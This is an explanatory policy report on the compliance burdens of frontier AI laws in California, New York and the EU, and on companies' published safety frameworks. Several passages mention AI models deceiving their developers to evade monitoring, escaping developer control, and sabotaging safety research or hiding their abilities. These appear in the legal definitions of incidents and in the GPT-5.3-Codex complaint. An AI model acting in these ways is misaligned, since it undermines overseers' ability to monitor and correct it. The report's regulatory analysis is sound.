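# Predicted and observed compliance burdens of frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

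## What do the three sets of rules require, and of whom?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They mostly require disclosure. Developers must document how they check a model for catastrophic risks, publish much of that documentation, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contained comparable duties. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which companies can sign as one way to show that they meet those duties. Critics warned that such laws would be expensive, but many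 of the warnings concerned bills stricter than the ones that passed.

### Which companies the rules reach

Lawmakers had to single out risky models before anyone could know what a given model would be able to do, so they used the amount of computation that goes into training as a rough stand-in for capability. In California and New York, a frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models.

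California and New York also apply a revenue test. Their costly duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The European Union has no revenue threshold, so a young company with a huge training run and hardly any revenue would have light duties in California and New York but the full set in the EU.

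The central document in both states is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A developer also publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents, which the law lists by type, to the state within a deadline. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The New York State Senate's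 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition in its amended text.

Side by side, the rules come to this:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act duties behind the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based |
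| Who has the heaviest duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | All: transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection. Large: framework, risk summaries, quarterly summaries on internal use | Much the same documents, without whistleblower rules. Large: also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: also risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports |
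| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties: August 2, 2025. Enforcement: August 2, 2026 |

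### California

The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer largely decides what to write on each topic. SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own, so it neither forbids the release of a dangerous model nor defines how much risk is too much. Once the framework is public, though, a developer that fails to follow it violates the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the commitments few and loosely worded. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

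In its transparency report, a smaller frontier developer need only give basic information about the model: its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers need not write a new document if this information is in the system card, the technical account that companies often release alongside a model.

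Incident reporting is the duty with a deadline, but reportable incidents should be rare. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, two involve death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which may be property damage alone. Only the fourth requires no injury or damage. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company needs staff who can recognize these incidents and a procedure for reporting them, though it may go years without filing a report.

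Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must run an anonymous channel for employees who work on these risks, and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports a concern. No frontier developer, large or small, may retaliate against these employees.

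The civil penalty is small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can seek it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so $1 million is always less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that puts a company in that category. Several violations could add up to more, and the law separately allows a wronged whistleblower to sue.

Much of what companies do under SB 53 is not public. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but may make redactions they can justify. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will not begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of incidents until 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides, or preempts, it.

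Many of the forecasts about California concerned a different bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, put safety protocols in place before training began, undergo annual independent audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the developer of a $100 million training run could have faced a first penalty of $10 million.

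### New York

The RAISE Act's requirements do not apply until January 1, 2027. Anything companies have done about them so far is preparation, and there is no evidence yet of what compliance costs or whether anyone complies.

The version that takes effect also differs from the one the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December on condition of changes. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which brought the act close to SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. That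 is very nearly right. The ten topics match, but New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

New York differs from California most plainly in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The deadline runs from the moment a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company still working out what happened may have to file. New York also requires a disclosure statement, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The text describes a filing rather than a license. The developer lists names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and renews the statement every two years or when something material changes.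 The penalty for not filing is up to $1,000 a day. Each large developer must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive these filings and can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. Nobody can yet estimate what those rules would cost. The office has opened registration, and in November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

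California and New York may each accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own, which could reduce the compliance burden. No such federal standard existed when Davis Polk, another law firm, reviewed the final New York act.

### The European Union

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties. These apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it has an office in Europe, according to the scope article in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act.

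Every such provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties concerning copyright or training data, so the European burden is broader even for models that pose no catastrophic risk. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and damage to fundamental rights, according to the summary of the Commission's announcement in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). They must report serious incidents "without undue delay," which the Code's safety chapter specifies as two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

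The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to models with systemic risk. Signatories that follow the Code can use it to prove compliance. Others must show compliance by some other adequate means, which the Commission expects to involve more administrative work and less legal certainty. The Commission made this forecast in support of its own Code, so it needs the same checking as the critics' forecasts.

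The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office can demand documents and obtain access to a model for evaluation. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that it can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

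The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026, did not change this date for general-purpose models, though news that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" has caused some confusion. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by how people use the AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. While the Omnibus was still a draft, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) later confirmed that those powers had begun on schedule.

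The EU's maximum fines are much larger than the American ones. The ceiling is the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so it rises above €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and it is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. By December 2026, however, the Commission had been able to impose these fines for only four months. During the first year, companies had a binding duty to comply, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so.

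### Three kinds of cost

"Compliance cost" can mean several things, and forecasts often do not specify which. The *direct cost* is the money and staff time a company spends on meeting a legal duty. The *incremental cost* is the part of the direct cost that the company would not have incurred without the law. *Indirect costs*, such as delayed releases and projects or firms that are never started, fall outside the compliance budget.

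Direct and incremental costs need separating when a company already published safety reports voluntarily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its staff spend 2,000 hours on the report for a new model, as they did for the last one, and that its lawyers now spend another 100 hours checking it against SB 53. The direct cost of the duty is 2,100 hours, but the incremental cost is only the lawyers' 100 hours, and it would be almost nothing if they didn't check the report.

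California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frontier AI frameworks as best practice, and New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. Both added that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information, so the laws must add more work for some companies than for others.

SB 53 still adds costs for careful companies that already had voluntary frameworks. A company could quietly drop a voluntary framework, but under a mandatory one it faces penalties for false statements or broken commitments, which adds the expense of legal review. The quarterly summaries for the Office of Emergency Services are also new work, since California had no channel for receiving them before the law. The law's incremental cost also depends on what the company would have kept publishing without it, which nobody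 can observe. If competition would have led the company to publish less, a comparison with last year's practice understates both the law's incremental cost and the amount of disclosure it has secured.

Indirect costs are even harder to measure than legal fees, which are recorded in invoices. When a statute leads a company not to build a model, that leaves no record, and a late release may have many causes besides the law.

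## What did critics and supporters predict?

Most of the forecasts date from the summer of 2024 and concern SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. On August 15, amendments removed the bill's threat of prosecution for perjury and a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Several of the best-known objections came before that date, so they partly describe provisions that were no longer in the bill when the legislature held its final votes two weeks later. In 2025, some of the same opponents opposed SB 53, and a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act also made forecasts.

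### Liability

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which then had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent its objections to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on August 2. One objection was that a developer would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms its model might cause and how far its own safety protocol might fail to prevent them. The firm argued that these are judgment calls, and that the officer who signed might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire possibility, however unlikely. It predicted that lawyers would therefore advise listing every risk they could think of, which would make the certificate less informative, and that fear of prosecution would discourage development. The firm conceded that perjury requires willfulness under California law, so an honest misjudgment should not lead to a conviction, and its forecast therefore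 depends on executives fearing prosecution anyway.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was more worried about liability for other people's acts. In a Fortune commentary, Li (2024) read the bill as holding a model's original developer liable alongside anyone who misused it. Since no developer can predict every use, she expected developers to "pull back and act defensively." *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the trade group Chamber of Progress, repeated an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball. A hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional email from the IT director of a wastewater plant, then uses the email to steal passwords. He writes all the malicious code himself, and his request looks innocent. Ball compared investigating the chatbot's developer to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

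Wiener thought this misdescribed the bill. As Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported, he said the attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe had then occurred. On that reading, Ball's hacker would create no liability unless the attack ended in disaster, and even then a developer that had taken precautions would be safe. But how much precaution would have been enough? The text that Andreessen Horowitz examined asked for "reasonable assurance" and explained only that this did not mean certainty. A developer unsure where a court would draw the line might well stay far back from it. (The final bill asked for "reasonable care" instead, a more familiar legal standard, though critics objected to that as well.)

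### Fixed costs and start-ups

Writing a safety protocol or hiring an auditor costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A hypothetical compliance bill of $2 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $20 million. Critics therefore expected SB 1047 to protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers," while start-ups pay for outside counsel and spend most of their money on computing. It added that the lack of agreed benchmarks for auditors would make audits harder for everyone. The law professor Mark Lemley similarly said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that "the Googles of the world" could set up compliance systems much more easily than start-ups.

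Chamber of Progress was also concerned that a new developer would have to pay for compliance and monitoring before it knew whether its product was viable. A June 2024 coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) warned that the expense, including fees to fund the new regulator, could discourage people from founding companies.

The companies that would supposedly benefit also opposed the bill, which weakens this argument slightly. According to CalMatters, Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. Both positions can be right, since a law may cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more.

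Supporters also replied that the bill would not cover most start-ups, because it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz answered that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, that the bill covered modified versions of a large model whatever they cost, and that growth in computing would soon bring many more companies under the bill. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

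Two of these answers are misleading. The money a start-up raises is not the cost of training one model, and the count of three models uses the wrong threshold. Developers had trained those models from scratch, for which the bill's threshold was 10^26. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The point about modified versions was stronger, and the bill came to include a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited this threshold as evidence that the bill reflected the open-source community's concerns.

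Even after the amendments, eight organizations predicted "burdensome compliance costs" and confusion about which models the bill covered (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*).

### Open models

Many small companies don't train their own frontier models but build products on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Critics thought SB 1047 would reduce the supply of these models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by Democrats on the House Science Committee (2024), predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for downstream misuse. She also objected to the required shutdown capability, or "kill switch," arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Li extended the argument to universities, where students study open models because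 they cannot afford to train their own.

Commentators disagreed about whether the bill's kill switch requirement applied to open models outside the original developer's control. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied to Li that, as he understood the latest version, it did not. Andreessen Horowitz read this exemption as covering modified versions of a model but not the original. The Carnegie Endowment noted that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer." Lemley agreed that such changes reduced the harm but still expected a significant burden, because a company that publishes its code cannot track what others do to it.

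Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the data company Databricks, made the most specific forecast. He told CalMatters that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. That result would have been hard to attribute to the law, though, because three of the six leading open models were already Chinese at the time.

### Trade secrets

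Andreessen Horowitz warned that the safety reports and audits required by SB 1047 would contain confidential information, which competitors could obtain through an ordinary public records request because the bill did nothing to protect it. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees who supported the bill, read its late-August version as allowing companies to redact sensitive information, which they considered a careful balance (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 2024).

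The same worry arose over SB 53, which relies even more on publication. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in August 2025 that a published safety protocol could give bad actors a roadmap. The protocol would have to describe in detail how the company tests for dangers and responds to them, and an attacker could search it for gaps. The group did not mention the bill's redaction clause. By July, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill already let developers make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided they described and justified each one. However, deciding what to redact takes legal work, and heavy redaction would defeat the purpose of publishing.

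### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024), whose own models SB 1047 would have covered, devoted most of its letter to arguing that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It reasoned that these are matters of national security and that states would compete with those agencies for a small pool of experts. It also predicted that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Chamber of Progress, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz feared departures too. OpenAI did not identify a provision that would slow its work, so no one can check how the bill would have had that effect. A year later, with SB 53 pending, OpenAI (2025) gave a reason, warning that differing state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

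### Objections to SB 53 itself

SB 53 dropped most of what critics had attacked in SB 1047, but opposition continued. The Business Software Alliance called it "extremely prescriptive" and said it "risks stifling the development of frontier models in California." Some of its objections were about how a compliance team would apply the text, such as how to decide whether a model would "materially contribute" to a death or "assist in" a cyberattack. Developers have no way to measure whether a model meets standards like these.

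The bill's August text counted any unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident, so a company would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access, even if the employee changed nothing. The group expected the state to receive too many trivial reports, while companies diverted staff from real incidents to meet the reporting deadline. It also considered the bill's requirement for outside audits from 2030 premature, because the auditing industry had few procedures or professional standards.

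Lawmakers then changed several of these provisions. The enacted law does not require audits, and unauthorized access to weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also recorded that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million and that reporting of risks from internal use became confidential instead of public. Chamber of Progress remained opposed, three other business groups would drop their opposition only if the bill changed further, and the AI company Anthropic supported the bill.

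After Newsom signed the law, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a skeptical column warning that transparency reports could expose trade secrets and "impose heavy compliance burdens." The columnist says that ChatGPT largely wrote those lines and that he can't take issue with its summary. His own forecast is milder. He considered most of the session's AI bills manageable, but thought that "new laws and regulations often suffocate ideas a little at a time," and that the constant prospect of more bills would itself make it harder for the industry to thrive. This forecast is also harder to test, because any damage might never show up in the record of a single law.

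### What supporters expected

Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, basic safety bill," and his allies expected low costs mainly because companies had already promised to do most of what it required. Saunders and Kokotajlo made this argument on August 22, 2024, after the main amendments, writing that developers, including OpenAI, had largely accepted the same duties in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They said the bill would mainly make companies show that they were keeping those promises. They called the feared exodus of developers "contrived" because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. If they were right on both points, the bill should have had little effect on the pace of innovation. They also quoted Anthropic's conclusion that the amended bill "presents a feasible compliance burden," which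 carries some weight because Anthropic would have had to comply with it.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored SB 1047, told Bloomberg that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's executive order on AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would advance "long-term innovation" as well as safety, partly by encouraging safety research.

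New York Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, defended the version the legislature first passed. Unlike SB 53, it would have barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores compared it with the state's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial institutions and its broader 2019 data security law. Those rules, he wrote, "formalized what responsible companies already do," and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. This implies that responsible AI companies would have to change little. But his example is weaker evidence of low costs than he suggests, because banks may have stayed only because leaving New York would have been even more expensive than complying.

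Bores also predicted that the act would change how companies behave. He described a race in which one company tests a model for six months while a rival tests for three and launches first. The first company then cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. He expected a legal minimum to stop this. If it does, some companies will test for longer than they otherwise would have, which costs money and may delay releases. Saunders and Kokotajlo have a similar difficulty. They complained that OpenAI had broken its own safety procedures, and following procedures that a company would otherwise have broken adds to its burden. Supporters can reconcile the two forecasts by saying that the cost falls mainly on careless companies, but then evidence that careful companies barely noticed the law would be of little use in judging whether it works.

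The European Commission made a narrower forecast, that signing the Code would mean less administrative work and more legal certainty. Meta, which refused to sign, predicted that the Code would create legal uncertainty.

### The forecasts as testable claims

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test the forecasts about it directly. We can use SB 53's record to test a forecast of harm only if SB 53 kept the provision that critics expected to cause it. SB 53 does not require certification under penalty of perjury or a shutdown capability, and it does not make developers liable for what users do with a model.

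| Forecast | Text it was about | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability makes developers hold back (Andreessen Horowitz, Li) | SB 1047; SB 53 lacks these provisions | Under a law with similar liability, developers cancel models and cite legal risk | Under such a law, developers keep building and releasing at the same pace |
| Fixed costs favor large companies (Andreessen Horowitz, Stanford Law School) | SB 1047; weaker under SB 53, which gives smaller developers lighter duties | Small frontier developers spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance, and fewer new ones appear | Small developers spend little, and new ones keep appearing |
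| Developers stop releasing open models (House Science Committee, Li) | SB 1047; SB 53 lacks the kill switch and the liability | A developer closes its models and cites the law | Developers covered by the law keep publishing weights |
| Disclosure exposes secrets or weaknesses (Business Software Alliance, R Street Institute) | SB 53, before and after enactment | A rival or attacker exploits something in a required document | Published documents contain little that was not already public, or redactions protect the rest |
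| Companies report too many trivial incidents (Business Software Alliance) | SB 53, August 2025 text; the final definition is narrower | The state receives many reports of harmless events | The state receives few reports, mostly of serious events |
| Companies or engineers leave California (OpenAI, Chamber of Progress) | SB 1047 | A developer moves, or withholds a model from the state, and cites the law | Developers stay and release models in California when they do elsewhere |
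| Innovation slows (OpenAI, Business Software Alliance) | SB 1047; SB 53 | Covered developers slow down relative to similar developers outside the law | Their pace matches that of similar developers outside the law |
| Responsible companies have to change little (Saunders and Kokotajlo, Bores) | SB 1047; RAISE Act as first passed | Documents and staffing closely resemble what companies had before | Companies hire many compliance staff, write much new material or delay releases to comply |
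| A legal minimum stops companies from cutting safety testing (Bores) | RAISE Act as first passed; the final act is closer to SB 53 | Testing periods stop shrinking, especially at companies that had cut them | Testing periods keep shrinking at companies the law covers |
| Signing reduces administrative work (European Commission) | The Code | Signatories spend less on showing compliance than similar companies that refused | Signatories spend as much or more |

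## What has SB 53 required of companies in practice?

Most of the evidence about SB 53's first eleven months comes from the safety documents companies published, because much of their other compliance work is confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI already had much of the material in these documents and rewrote it to fit the law. The confidential duties are newer, and outsiders know very little about how much work they take.

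### The published frameworks

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) dated its framework December 30 and stated on the first page that it complies with the law. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect.

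The delay does not prove that OpenAI violated SB 53. The law requires a framework, but it does not have to be a new one, and OpenAI had had a published Preparedness Framework since 2023 that covered many of the same topics. When a watchdog group accused the company of violating SB 53 in February, the group relied on that older document, and OpenAI's reply was about what the document meant. The dispute did not settle whether the older framework covered all ten topics on the law's list.

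| Company | Framework | Date | Other rules it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025 | "Other regulatory requirements," which the announcement does not name |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 30, 2025; revised June 30, 2026 | The revision uses terms from the EU Code |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | The EU Code |

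SB 53 applies to any other company above its thresholds too, so these are three examples and not a full list.

All three companies wrote their documents with more than one set of rules in mind. OpenAI's document is both its frontier AI framework for California and the public summary of the safety framework that the Code calls for. xAI's revised framework (2026) sorts model behavior into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, and cites the Code's safety chapter in a footnote as a source of terminology.

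When a company uses one document to comply with several laws, it is hard to isolate how much work each law requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework covering both California and the EU takes 1,000 hours to write, while one for California alone would take 800 and one for the EU alone 900. California's law would add only 100 hours for a company that already had to satisfy the EU, and the EU's would add 200 for one that already had to satisfy California. A company could therefore truthfully report a small added burden from each law, 300 hours in total, even though it spent 1,000 hours complying with both.

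### What the law added to older documents

Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, explaining how it manages extreme risks, and it released detailed system cards with new models. Its SB 53 compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; loss of control; protection of model weights; and incident response. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that much of this "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years." The company had a reason to make compliance sound easy, because it had endorsed SB 53 and was asking Congress for a similar federal law. But its older policy is public, and it described the company's tests and safeguards before California required it to do so.

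OpenAI's two documents differ more visibly. The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework uses California's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The April 2025 edition had also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, but the new framework covers "harmful manipulation," including influence operations and election interference. The Code requires companies to address manipulation and SB 53 does not mention it, so California did not cause this second change.

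Other additions are administrative. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in Europe. It will reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. It will take material changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of the Irish company, and publish them with reasons within 30 days, the deadline set by SB 53. It also promises to decide every six months whether a model's safety report needs updating, but only for models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

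OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the lowest cyber tier may give no more help than public resources do, while one in the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and has set none for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing before release. SB 53 allows this because it requires a company to describe its approach but not to have finished it.

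OpenAI's wording is vague in places where the law is also vague. According to the official summary of SB 53 (Governor of California, 2025), a framework must show that the company has incorporated national and international standards, among other things. OpenAI says its approach to risk management is "informed by" two such standards, ISO 42001 and one from the US standards agency NIST, but doesn't explain which parts it follows. It is more specific about information security, where it has certifications and outside audits. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and that its process covers internally deployed models "in some cases," when the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Statements like these are quick to write and contain few commitments that a company could break.

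Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their older policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and reserves it for what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

This arrangement limits legal risk. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its frontier AI framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is easier to drop. Anthropic argued that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later." That is true of commitments in the compliance framework, but much less so of any that Anthropic leaves in its voluntary policy. Voluntary policies still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements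 about catastrophic risk.

### Transparency reports

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. This seems to have required little new writing from companies that already wrote system cards, which can double as transparency reports. OpenAI records its risk assessments in what it calls a Safety and Security Model Report, its equivalent of California's transparency report, and also publishes details in system cards. It released a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the law's second month in effect.

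Under SB 53, companies can no longer publish the report late or skip it. The Carnegie Endowment, writing about the bill's July 2025 text, observed that developers were inconsistent about whether and when they published model cards and what they included. A company that used to finish the card weeks after releasing a model now has to finish it by the release date or delay the model. The extra burden therefore depends on a company's earlier habits, and a rushed release could be a greater burden than writing the report. The report is also public, whereas similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act go directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a company has to consider what rivals and attackers could learn from the report.

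### Summaries and incident reports

SB 53's clearest addition to what companies already did concerns models that they use internally. When the Carnegie Endowment examined the July 2025 bill, no major developer was conducting and publishing risk assessments for such models. The enacted law dropped the bill's publication requirement and instead requires large developers to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer on the default three-month schedule would have had to submit three summaries by the end of September.

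How much work this involves depends on how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. If the gap is a few weeks, the company can use most of the same testing for its transparency report. A company that uses a model internally for half a year, or never releases it, needs an assessment that it might not otherwise have written. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how long they are or whether every large developer has sent them.

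OpenAI handles incidents under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff first decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. A response team then contains it and investigates the cause. Next, the company checks whether any law requires a report and, if so, gathers and files the relevant findings by the deadline.

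Most of those steps would make sense even without a legal duty to report, because the company would still want to find and fix the problem. SB 53 mainly adds the legal check and the filing. The check can take some effort because OpenAI's plan deliberately uses broader definitions than the law does, so someone has to compare each serious event with the statute in time to meet the law's deadline.

California has not published a count of the incidents that companies have reported. The bill that the Legislature passed requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce anonymized annual reports on these incidents beginning January 1, 2027, and requires the Attorney General to do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The office's first report should show roughly how many incidents companies have reported. It might not show how serious they were, because the office must leave out information that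 would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### Whistleblower procedures

According to a summary on Mondaq by the law firm Jones Day, SB 53 requires developers to tell certain employees about their rights and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. Large developers must also send monthly updates and, at least once a quarter, share employees' concerns and the company's responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporting employee has accused.

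A large company probably has an ethics hotline already, but few ordinary hotlines would have all these features. Someone has to write the monthly updates and keep accused executives out of the quarterly briefings. The company also needs a way to send updates to people who report anonymously.

The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The narrower definition gives companies fewer people to notify and fewer concerns to investigate under the statute, but it leaves employees with weaker protection.

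### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The case is a good test of how binding a framework is, because the accusation depended on a few words in OpenAI's own framework.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

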